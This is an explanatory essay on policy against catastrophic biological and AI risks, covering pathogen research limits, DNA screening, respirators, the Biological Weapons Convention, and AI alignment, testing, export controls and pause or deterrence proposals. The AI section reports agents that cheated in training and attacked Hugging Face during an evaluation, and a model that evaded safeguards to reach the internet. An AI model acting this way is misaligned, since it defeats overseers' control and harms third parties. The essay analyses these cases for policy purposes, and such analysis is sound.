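Anyone who wants to start a pandemic has to know which pathogen to use. In 2022 Esvelt wrote that nobody had publicly identified a virus likely to cause a new pandemic, although perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates had the skills to build a virus from its published genetic sequence. He worries about well-meaning programmes that look for such viruses in animals, because publishing a convincing candidate would make it available to all of those people.

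Esvelt estimates that finding pandemic-capable viruses and publishing them would kill a hundred people for every one it saved. He believes animals carry more than a hundred such viruses for every severe natural pandemic in a century, so any one virus has at most about a 1 percent chance of causing such a pandemic in that time. He also puts the chance that somebody deliberately releases a published virus at 1 percent a year, or one release per century on average. A release is therefore about a hundred times as likely as a natural pandemic from the same virus, so the estimate holds even if finding the virus would have completely prevented that pandemic. But the yearly 1 percent is a guess based on a handful of past extremists, and at 0.01 percent a year the lives lost and saved would balance.

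Esvelt proposes a treaty, modelled on the nuclear test ban, against the few kinds of experiment that show whether a virus could cause a pandemic. He thinks vaccine research does not need them. The treaty would need less policing than most arms agreements because test data for a virus are easy to fake. A rogue state that cheated could not frighten anyone with its results until others had confirmed them, so the treaty would only have to stop reputable laboratories from publishing. Esvelt would also make institutions liable for catastrophes that kill ten million people or more and require them to buy insurance, so professional risk analysts would have to put a price on the danger.

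No test-ban treaty for pathogens exists. In May 2025 an American executive order suspended federal funding for research that makes pathogens more dangerous until officials had written a new policy, but the order does not bind private or foreign laboratories that take no American money. A test ban would mainly guard against naturally occurring viruses, which would probably leave survivors even if an attacker released several at once.

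Scientists have shown the most restraint over mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms that many immune defences might fail to stop. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie says that most of the scientists who once wanted to build them have led the effort to make doing so taboo. He guesses that this has cut the chance of extinction from mirror bacteria by a factor of two to four, to perhaps 0.25 percent. If he is roughly right, the effort has used very little money to greatly reduce the risk from the kind of pathogen that could most plausibly reach isolated survivors.

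Mirror bacteria were an unusually easy case for cooperation. A mirror bacterium would threaten the leaders of whichever state released it, and its makers could hardly test it as a deterrent. In the race model's terms, a state would gain almost nothing by making one first. Some scientists think one would cost about $500 million to make, far more than the roughly $3 million a year that the Aum Shinrikyo cult spent on chemical and biological weapons.

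In the 1970s biologists paused some work on recombining DNA until scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safe ways to do it. A pause on mirror bacteria would have to be permanent, and researchers have not yet agreed where it should begin. Most mirror molecules are harmless, but making a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would bring scientists closer to making a whole mirror bacterium. Snyder-Beattie fears that scientists will stop just short of the whole organism and that AI will then help somebody else take the last steps.

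### Screening orders for DNA

To build a virus from its sequence, a laboratory needs synthetic DNA, which it normally orders from a specialist supplier. Suppliers can screen each order by comparing it with a list of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which by Esvelt's figure supply about 80 percent of the world market, do this voluntarily, but nobody verifies that they continue to. Other suppliers can save money by not screening, because the software raises many false alarms that experts have to examine.

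Esvelt estimates that secure and universal screening would cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold, but existing screening has performed badly. In 2024 his group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them.

SecureDNA, a project that Esvelt co-founded, offers suppliers free screening and checks orders in encrypted form, so customers' trade secrets stay private. Its list of hazards can include some that scientists have reported in confidence, mixed with harmless decoys. Small machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench are a harder problem because they bypass the suppliers. Esvelt wants the law to require that these machines work only when connected to a screening service. The American order of May 2025 gave officials 90 days to strengthen the screening rules, and they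 missed the deadline.

Screening of DNA orders is a serious obstacle for a terrorist but a minor one for a government, which can make its own DNA. It is also better at stopping known pathogens than new ones, and a pathogen that could cause extinction would almost certainly be new.

### Detecting an outbreak early

Ordinary disease surveillance begins when patients fall ill, so an infection with a long silent phase can spread unnoticed. HIV circulated for more than fifty years before doctors discovered it in the 1980s, and its severe symptoms usually take eight to ten years to appear. An airborne disease with the same delay could infect most people before anyone knew it was deadly.

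An alternative to testing for specific pathogens is to sequence all the genetic material in sewage or aircraft air filters. When a pathogen spreads exponentially, its genetic fragments also become exponentially more common, and software can search for that pattern. *The four pillars* sets the goal of recognising any new pathogen at least a month before most of the world would have caught it. If infections double every three days, a month is ten doublings, a factor of about 1,000, so the alarm has to come by the time 0.1 percent of people have caught the disease. That would still be too late for the roughly 8 million people already infected.

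Snyder-Beattie thinks a first version of a sequencing system for early warning would cost less than $100 million a year. Esvelt estimates that full coverage of the 328 American ports of entry would cost under $1 billion a year, and basic monitoring of the world's main airports as little as tens of millions. Pilot projects have begun, but this kind of sequencing has yet to provide the first warning of a new pandemic. A warning helps only those who can act on it, for example by closing an island's ports or handing out respirators.

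### Respirators and clean air

Someone designing a pathogen has countless options, but any pathogen that infects people must enter the body. Snyder-Beattie, in *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, attributes more than 95 percent of the risk to attacks on people rather than on crops or the environment. Barriers that keep pathogens out of the body should therefore work against nearly every threat, including organisms nobody has thought of. The lungs are the hardest route to close, because people cannot stop breathing.

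Snyder-Beattie favours the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber mask with replaceable filters, which typically costs less than $50 and can be stored for ten to twenty years. It lets through about one particle in 100. If it also filters exhaled air, two people who both wear one reduce exposure by a factor of 100 × 100, or 10,000. He says that basically nothing gets through that, not even measles. But Esvelt reckons that a person who shares a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious units, so one could still get through.

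Between 12 and 45 million Americans would have to leave home to keep essential services running. Forty million respirators at $50 each would cost $2 billion. *The four pillars* also suggests that 30 million might cost less than $500 million, which would require cheaper masks, at under $17 each. Supplying a tenth of the world's population at $50 each would cost about $41 billion.

The filters are reliable, but it is less certain that people would wear the masks properly for months and take them off only in clean places, as they would have to. Snyder-Beattie expects fear of certain death to motivate them. Covid-19 did not test this, because it was far less deadly and the American stockpile of disposable masks was too small even for essential workers.

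Cleaner air would protect people without any effort on their part. Ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 200 to 230 nanometres kills germs but barely penetrates the skin or the surface of the eye. According to Esvelt, a dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre eliminates about 90 percent of the infectious germs in the air. When he wrote, an American safety body allowed 478 millijoules per square centimetre a day on the skin. Spread over eight hours, that limit allows a dose every one to two minutes, which would clean the air of an office but would not stop the germs from a cough across a table. An international body's limit was about twenty times lower, so the same dose would take 20 to 40 minutes.

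At the time, nobody had tested whether the lamps reduced infections in human populations, and they cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square metres. Esvelt hopes that employers will eventually pay for them to reduce common infections, which cost the American economy about $300 billion a year. If they do, the lamps would also provide protection against rare catastrophes.

Mirror bacteria would be harder to keep out, because they could blow in from soil and plants. Snyder-Beattie wants to find out whether people could turn ordinary buildings into clean rooms within two weeks, for instance by making filters from household insulation and using the furnace fan to push air through them. His target is a 1,000- to 100,000-fold reduction, and he would spend $5 million to $10 million a year on the research. He calls the idea speculative. Even if it worked, people would have to go out for food and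 to run power stations, so they would also need good respirators.

### Vaccines and drugs

Scientists can now design a vaccine within a day of sequencing a new virus, but testing, making and distributing it takes much longer. Rich countries have set a target of 100 days. Esvelt points out that the omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus infected about a quarter of Americans within 100 days of its sequencing in November 2021. An attacker who released a virus in several airports would give it a faster start than omicron had.

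An attacker can also choose a pathogen for which there is no adequate medical defence. There is still no vaccine for HIV after forty years of work, and the Soviet programme bred plague that resisted more than 15 antibiotics. Snyder-Beattie estimates that the entire American output of antibiotics would protect only about a tenth of the country's people against mirror bacteria, and they would have to take the drugs every day for the rest of their lives.

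The costs favour the attacker too. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent more than $1 billion on over 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine. A researcher later made horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, for about $100,000, so the vaccine cost about 10,000 times as much. A respirator narrows this gap because it works regardless of the pathogen, so a defender can buy it once to protect against many possible attacks.

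Vaccines are the best way out of an ordinary pandemic and perhaps the only way to end a very bad one, since people can't wear masks indefinitely. Esvelt suggests a system that could sequence a new pathogen within one day of detecting an epidemic, and within ten days make 100,000 tests and 100,000 doses of a trial vaccine for the people around the first cases. This could stop a natural outbreak in one place, but would do much less against a dozen simultaneous releases.

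### Refuges

A refuge is a place where some people could survive even if every other defence failed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues express the risk of extinction as a product of probabilities, and a refuge lowers only one of them, the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. It might need to hold only a few thousand people to do this.

Quarantine on islands has worked before. In 1918 American Samoa let ships' passengers ashore only under strict control and had no deaths from influenza, while neighbouring Western Samoa, which let an infected ship land, lost about a fifth of its people. Finland and Switzerland have shelters for their whole populations that can keep out biological agents, but these would protect only about 0.2 percent of humanity for as long as the food lasted.

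Further protection soon becomes expensive. Carl Shulman, who worked on the race model with Armstrong and Bostrom, guesses that some rich countries could live under the conditions of the safest laboratories if they had years of warning. They would have to grow food in sealed greenhouses and, as in the Second World War, devote most of their economic output to the effort. He doubts that governments would spend so much on a speculative danger and expects at most a limited number of such facilities. A limited number could be enough to prevent extinction if the people inside could outlast the pathogen, but if it persisted in the soil, they might never be able to leave.

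### What a life-year costs

Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried to calculate whether spending on extinction is worthwhile compared with other biosecurity. They started from a World Bank estimate that $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year would bring every country's human and animal health services up to minimum standards, and would prevent at least 20 percent of pandemics. They put the cost for a century at $250 billion. They assumed that this would cut deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20 percent but the risk of extinction by only 1 percent, because an attacker who wanted to kill everyone would plan around it. The cost of saving one year of life is then

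C / (N × L × R)

where C is the total cost, N the expected number of events in a century, L the life-years lost in each, and R the share of the risk that the spending removes.

| Event | N | L | R | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that kills 10,000 to 100,000 people | 1 | 0.5 to 5 million | 20% | $250,000 to $2.5 million |
| Extinction, by the 2008 survey | 0.0005 to 0.02 | 10¹⁶ | 1% | $0.125 to $5 |
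| Extinction, by laboratory accidents and misuse | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | 10¹⁶ | 1% | $31 to $1,600 |
| Extinction, by the pattern of deaths in attacks and wars | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | 10¹⁶ | 1% | $18 to $50 |

The figure of 10¹⁶ life-years assumes that a population of 10 billion lasts another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* did, and that nothing else ends humanity first. If the total risk stayed at Ord's one in six per century, humanity could expect only about six more centuries, and every extinction figure in the table would be roughly 1,700 times higher.

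Governments also tend to care more about the near future. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discounted later benefits by 5 percent a year, the cost per life-year based on the survey was $1,300 to $52,000, still below the $100,000 that rich countries consider reasonable in health care. The cost was $330,000 to $16 million using the laboratory method, and $190,000 to $500,000 using the pattern of deaths. At this discount rate, the spending therefore meets the health-care standard only if a government relies on the survey, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider less objective than their other two methods.

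The 1 percent is another guess. If better clinics removed only 0.01 percent of the risk of extinction, each of those costs would be a hundred times higher. The comparison also leaves out natural pandemics, although the World Bank's estimate was about pandemics. Counting one pandemic per century that killed 50 million people, as influenza did in 1918, would lower the cost to $500 per life-year. The spending would then be good value even if extinction were ignored. Millett and Snyder-Beattie conclude that reducing the risk of extinction is at least 100 times more cost-effective than standard biosecurity, but compared with this $500, the advantage is at most 28 times under their two lower estimates.

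### How rivals would see these measures

The four questions about side effects on conflict give different answers for each measure.

| Measure | Needs rivals to agree? | Effect on how threatened they feel | Builds inspection or contacts? | Protects a country that acts alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on research | Yes, for full effect | Reassuring, if they believe it | Some, among scientists | Very little |
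| DNA screening | Yes, for full effect | Little | Some, through shared systems | Partly |
| Early detection | No, but shared data help | Slightly reassuring | Yes, if countries share results | Partly |
| Respirators and clean air | No | Little | Hardly any | Yes |
| Vaccines and drugs | No | Reassuring if shared, alarming if secret | Some, through trials and supply | Yes, if they come in time |
| Refuges | No | Little, unless they look like preparation for war | Hardly any | Yes, for the people inside |

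Respirators and air-cleaning equipment come closest to leaving conflict unchanged, because a country can install them without other countries' agreement. They may slightly discourage attacks by making pathogens less useful as weapons. But the usual reason to think that no state would release a contagious disease is that it would spread back and kill the state's own people, and a government that had protected its population would have less to fear from that. This risk is smaller with respirators than with a secret vaccine, because rivals can see the stockpile and buy the same masks.

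Measures that need agreement between countries offer more opportunities for contact. Chinese, European and American researchers developed SecureDNA together, with a plan for a neutral Swiss foundation to run it. Such links are modest, and concern for security can also increase rivalry. The Hoover Institution's *Biosecurity Really* (2025) counts the loss of American leadership in biotechnology as itself a biosecurity risk. A government that takes this view will treat a rival's progress in medicine as a threat.

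Secret defensive research is the most likely to cause alarm. A government may want to know which viruses could start a pandemic so that it can prepare vaccines, but Esvelt warns that such a classified programme would look like weapons work to anyone who heard of it. Outsiders would see scientists collecting dangerous pathogens and refusing to explain why. Telling defensive research from weapons work has been a problem in international law on biological weapons for fifty years.

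### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins in types or quantities that peaceful purposes do not justify. It allows work on dangerous pathogens because vaccine makers need them, so whether a stock of anthrax breaks the treaty depends on what its owner intends to do with it.

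The Biological Weapons Convention does not provide for inspections, mainly because the Soviet Union would not accept them on its territory. The United States had already given up its own germ weapons in 1969, partly because its leaders thought them of little military use, and Western governments settled for a promise from each member not to have such weapons. A member that suspects another of breaking this promise can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

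The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. It hid much of the work in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat and, by Snyder-Beattie's account, spent up to 1 percent of its defence budget on biological weapons. At an institute that studied plague, most of the staff believed they were protecting people from the disease, while an inner circle used their results to make weapons. Inspectors could have interviewed nearly everyone there and heard only honest denials. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992.

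Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. To the extent that this belief drove the Soviet programme, it was a coordination failure. Both sides would have been safer without such weapons, and the Soviet Union built an arsenal against a threat that did not exist. Inspections might have corrected the mistake, though they would not have stopped leaders who wanted the weapons anyway. In the 1990s Britain, the United States and Russia tried visiting each other's sites, but the visits caused more disputes than trust and soon ended.

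From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant sites and admit inspectors. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its officials argued that inspections would miss states determined to cheat, because weapons work looks like ordinary research, and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. In December the United States asked the treaty's review conference to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the conference adjourned without agreement.

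Weeks after the American rejection, the *New York Times* revealed that US agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant that could have made germs. The government said both projects were defensive and legal, and it may have been right, but it would hardly have accepted the same explanation from Russia.

The treaty still has no inspectors. In 2017, according to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, three people supported it on less than $1 million a year, while the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had more than 450 posts and about $77 million. In December 2022 the treaty's members set up a working group to strengthen it, with compliance and verification on the agenda. The group hoped to finish by the end of 2025 and must finish before the next review conference, due by 2027. In December 2024 its members failed to agree even on creating two modest bodies,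 one to follow advances in science and one to help members with peaceful biology.

The treaty has made germ weapons disreputable, and no government now admits to having them. That probably deters some states from starting a programme. But the treaty has done little to reassure states about each other, and the American State Department believes that Russia and North Korea have active programmes. An agreement without checks can thus leave states as suspicious as before. One with intrusive checks might reassure them more, but rivals have to trust each other somewhat before they will accept it.

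### What shared outbreaks have done to relations between states

The global eradication of smallpox is the best example of rivals working together against a disease. The Soviet Union proposed it in 1958, during the Cold War, and donated huge quantities of vaccine. The United States later supplied money and staff. The campaign succeeded and cost less than $300 million, but it did not change the rivalry much. Soviet scientists continued to develop smallpox as a weapon during the campaign.

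Covid-19 threatened almost every government at once, yet relations between the United States and China worsened. Scientists cooperated at first. In January 2020 Chinese researchers published the virus's genome, which let laboratories abroad start designing vaccines within days. By March President Trump was calling it the "Chinese virus", and a spokesman for China's foreign ministry had suggested that the American army might have brought it to Wuhan. Trump then moved to leave the World Health Organization (WHO), which he accused of serving China. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China rose from 60 percent in 2019 to 73 percent in July 2020.

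Not all of this was due to the virus, as the two countries had been fighting over trade since 2018. The pandemic added a dispute, still unsettled between them, over whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory. After a deliberate attack, that kind of dispute could lead to war. Esvelt advises against promising to retaliate, because an attacker could set two countries against each other by framing one of them. He recommends investing in forensic methods that can trace who designed and released a pathogen. These would help to keep the peace even if they did nothing to slow the disease, provided that both governments believed the findings.

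The pandemic led to a treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025, but they postponed the hardest part to an annex. Poorer countries want a fair share of the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from the pathogens these countries provide, while richer countries want fast access to those pathogens. According to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article hostile to the agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20 percent of their output in an emergency, at least half of it as a donation.

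WHO members missed their first deadline for the annex, in May 2026. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text, although an Ebola epidemic was under way in Congo when the round opened. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports progress on both pathogen access and benefit sharing, with three more rounds planned between January and March. No country can ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, as Deutschlandfunk's *WHO-Chef Tedros fordert Ratifizierung von Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) explains.

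*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes September's round as calm and pleasant, although the delegates had not agreed on which pathogens the annex covers, which laboratories and databases would take part, or how an advisory group would report. This is some evidence that a shared threat keeps states talking. But the main argument is over vaccines, between rich and poor countries, which are not the countries most likely to fight each other. The United States' withdrawal from the WHO took effect in January 2026.

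The exchange would be most useful in ordinary pandemics. A pathogen that could kill everyone might do most of its damage before there were any vaccines to share, so early warning would matter more than the 20 percent. States have often punished countries that gave such warnings. When South African scientists reported the omicron variant in November 2021, other governments banned flights from southern Africa within days. A country that expects such treatment has a reason to delay its next report, and a promise of vaccines months later may not outweigh it.

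## Measures against unaligned AI, and their effect on conflict

A country that reports an outbreak early may lose its air links, and an AI company that slows down for safety may lose customers to a rival that does not. These penalties matter more for AI, because nothing protects people from an unaligned system the way a respirator protects them from a pathogen. If a system built elsewhere escapes control and kills people everywhere, people in a country that built only safe systems will die too. Most measures are therefore meant to change what developers build, how fast they build it, or who else can get it.

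### Making systems pursue the intended goals

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Some do this by changing how the systems are trained. OpenAI attributed the attack on Hugging Face partly to training exercises that had rewarded complex forms of cheating, so one remedy is to find and fix such exercises. Anthropic is revising both its training exercises and the text from which its models first learn, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Other researchers examine the calculations inside a model for plans that its answers do not reveal. Still others assume a model may be unaligned despite these efforts and limit the damage it could do, for instance by having a second model monitor it and a person approve risky steps.

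If this work succeeded, safe systems would no longer be much harder to build than dangerous ones. The third premise of Carlsmith's argument is that they will be much harder, and he gives it a probability of 40 percent. Halving that probability would halve his total estimate, from 5.1 to about 2.6 percent.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone, so researchers could learn little from them about dangerous models. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. That is a good reason to study current models closely, but nobody knows how large the reduction would be.

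The results of alignment research are easy to share. If a Chinese company copies an American method for stopping models from cheating, Americans become safer too, and China gains little that it could threaten them with. The main exception is that making a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army.

Better alignment could still lead developers to take more risks. A small extension of the race model suggests that this depends on what the research changes. With two uninformed teams, and µ and e both at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 50 percent. If research halves how much each precaution slows a team, both teams choose complete safety. If it instead removes a fifth of the danger from any system, however careless the team, precautions prevent less danger but slow teams as much as before. Each team then cuts its safety level to 25 percent, and the chance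 of disaster rises from 50 to 60 percent. In this example, the second kind of research makes the world safer only if it removes more than half of the danger. During a race, research that makes precautions slow teams less is therefore more likely to help than research that makes carelessness less dangerous.

### Testing, and who does it

Developers test a model before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, and for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the people who run it. A good result is weak evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. Testing before release can also come too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation inside OpenAI, so a rule covering only public release would not have stopped them.

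Amodei therefore wants the law to require risk assessments earlier, when a company starts to train a new leading model and when its own staff start to use it. He also proposes embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees, as some bank supervisors do. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI after the July attack. Some OpenAI staff first noticed the activity in May, and an embedded evaluator might have learned then that agents were exchanging messages. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators.

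Countries can share test methods without sharing models, which makes testing one of the easier subjects for rivals to discuss. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

### Keeping models and chips from others

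A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic trains its most sensitive models on isolated computers, has fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its systems and is gradually replacing other companies' software with its own, all to keep thieves from copying the weights and removing the model's safeguards. These measures also make it harder for a model to copy itself to outside computers.

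Security also hides a project from foreign governments. A rival that cannot see how far along or how careful an American company is may assume the worst and rush its own work. Soviet officials did this when they assumed that the United States still had germ weapons.

Export controls are openly directed at a rival. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters article, reports that American rules let Chinese buyers with a licence get the H200, Nvidia's second-best AI chip, but nothing more advanced. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules further, including for chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent. Bessent says that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

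A longer lead can make the leader safer, but greater enmity makes it less safe. In the race model, when every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity. If export controls lengthen the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raise the enmity from 0.6 to 1, the leader's safety level falls from 50 to 40 percent. Nobody has measured either effect, so the model shows only that a longer lead is not enough to make the controls worthwhile.

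The controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent reports few Chinese orders for the H200 as the country builds its own, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. If China catches up, the controls will no longer slow Chinese AI, and the United States will lose a convenient way to estimate how many advanced chips China has. Any later agreement would need such an estimate.

### Company rules and national laws

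The largest developers have written policies that make further steps depend on test results. In November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from that month to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Mynavi News reports that smaller research projects continue and that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and related work. It also reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

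Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, its researchers will not use it to make later models more capable, though they may use it for safety work. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human involvement. If a company produced such a model every four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12 percent, and a 90-day wait by at most 75 percent. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

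OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different rule a few hours after Anthropic's announcement. It would limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence and require companies to have safeguards in place before each new level. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer version of the same explainer, reports that the first safeguard would be monitoring, to let people see and understand what a model is doing. OpenAI would measure progress by how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist concedes that laboratories calculate this differently, so rivals could not easily check each other's figures.

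A company can also rewrite its own rules, as Anthropic did with its threshold for new biological weapons. Caution also costs a company money while its rivals press on. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after a model evaded safeguards and gained access to the internet. The company said that the pause hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Rivals could share the cost by slowing down together, but such an agreement might be an illegal cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful.

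A law avoids that problem by binding every company in the country. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. The European Union requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's code of practice lists loss of control as one of these risks, as Chin (2025) notes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. Neither law limits how fast AI may advance. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that safety advocates asked for transparency laws and export controls first because nothing stronger seemed possible.

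By November he was also asking Congress to require risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, and to let officials block a model that poses unacceptable risks. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and officials could stop training if safety had not kept pace with capability. States could usually set stricter rules. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

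Both remain proposals. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation has largely stalled, and that the Democrats, who take over both houses of Congress in January, may pass a bill despite a cool response from the White House.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some safety experts think Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic in 2025 of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, whereas the argument about AI is public and most people distrust the industry. A leading company could profit from rules that also make people safer, so the accusation is more a reason to examine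 the plan's details than to reject it.

The table applies the four questions about conflict to each measure.

| Measure | State in late 2026 | Needs rivals to agree? | Effect on how threatened they feel | Builds inspection or contacts? | Works if one side acts alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Under way | No | Little | Some, among scientists | For its own systems |
| Testing and evaluators | Mostly voluntary | No | Little | Yes, if countries share methods | For its own systems |
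| Security against theft | Under way | No | Alarming if it hides progress | No | Partly |
| Export controls | In force | No | Alarming | No | Partly |
| Company rules | In force, voluntary | No | Slightly reassuring | Some, through evaluators | For its own systems |
| National law | Some duties in force, stronger ones proposed | No | Slightly reassuring | Some, through inspectors | Within its territory |
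| Agreement to slow or halt | Proposed | Yes | Reassuring if each side can check | Yes | Hardly |

### Agreements to slow or halt development

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends that governments build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere on demand. Governments would then use it, and keep the most advanced work stopped until researchers can justify going on, which might take decades. Barnett and Scher point out that people who doubt the danger can still support building the Off Switch, because it would also help against terrorists.

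Checks on AI development would concentrate on computing hardware. Training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, in buildings that use a great deal of electricity, and the chips and buildings are much harder to hide than an idea or a file. But the same chips can train a dangerous model or help to design a medicine, so inspectors have to find out what the chips are doing as well as where they are. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar problem, since it permits dangerous germs for peaceful purposes.

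The checks must also be frequent enough to leave time to react. Suppose a government could divert chips in secret and train a forbidden system in six months. Inspectors who visited every three months would discover the missing chips with at least three months left. If they visited once a year, the system might be finished before they arrived.

Chip counts become less useful as programmers learn to do more with fewer chips. If the number needed for a dangerous system halved every year, a system that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years, few enough to fit in a warehouse or a university. A halt of several decades would therefore also have to restrict some research, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

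Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The two governments would not need to be friendly, but they would have to admit inspectors, or accept equivalent technical checks, in places where they also do military and commercial work. Without such checks, an agreement to pause could make the race worse, since each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and might do the same.

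### Four strategies, and which of them risk war

Barnett and Scher describe four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI and rate the dangers of each:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Permanent bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop dangerous work, then stop it | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project: the American government races for control of AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
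| Light-Touch: companies go on much as now | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage: countries slow each other by threatening to disrupt AI projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings are the judgements of two people who favour the first scenario and believe that superintelligence built soon would escape control by default. Someone less worried about this risk would lower the ratings in the first column but could leave the war column unchanged.

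The National Project risks war because it could put one country permanently in charge. A rival that expected this would have a reason to attack before the project was finished. Light-Touch is less provocative, but Barnett and Scher doubt that it can last, because they expect governments to step in once military and economic power depends on AI.

The fourth scenario resembles a proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, they would sabotage the attempt, first with spies and cyberattacks and if necessary by striking that state's data centres. Each state would know this and hold back. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that the great powers are already more or less in this position, and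 that governments should make it stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities.

The plan is attractive because it needs no treaty and little trust. A cyberattack that ruins a training run kills nobody, and the fear of one might slow everyone down. But while a nuclear power threatens to strike back after an attack, which is usually unmistakable, an AI power would have to strike first, based on a guess about what a rival's computers were about to produce. No agreed line separates an ordinary new model from a bid for dominance. If the chance of a serious false alarm were 5 percent a year, the chance of at least one within ten years would be about 40 percent.

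Barnett and Scher also doubt that the balance would last. Each state would have to be able to monitor and disrupt its rivals' projects, so security would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough to let in foreign spies. Anthropic's measures against theft work against this plan, as would any advance that let developers train a leading model with fewer chips.

Their low rating for war under a halt is also somewhat doubtful, because it assumes that states have accepted the agreement and keep to it. If a country refused to join or was caught cheating, others would have to decide whether to use force, and bombing its data centres would be much the same act as under deterrence. But a halt has an advantage: states would already have agreed what was forbidden, how to check it and what would follow a violation, so an attack based only on suspicion would be less likely, though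 still possible.

### Rogue actors and abuse by the powerful

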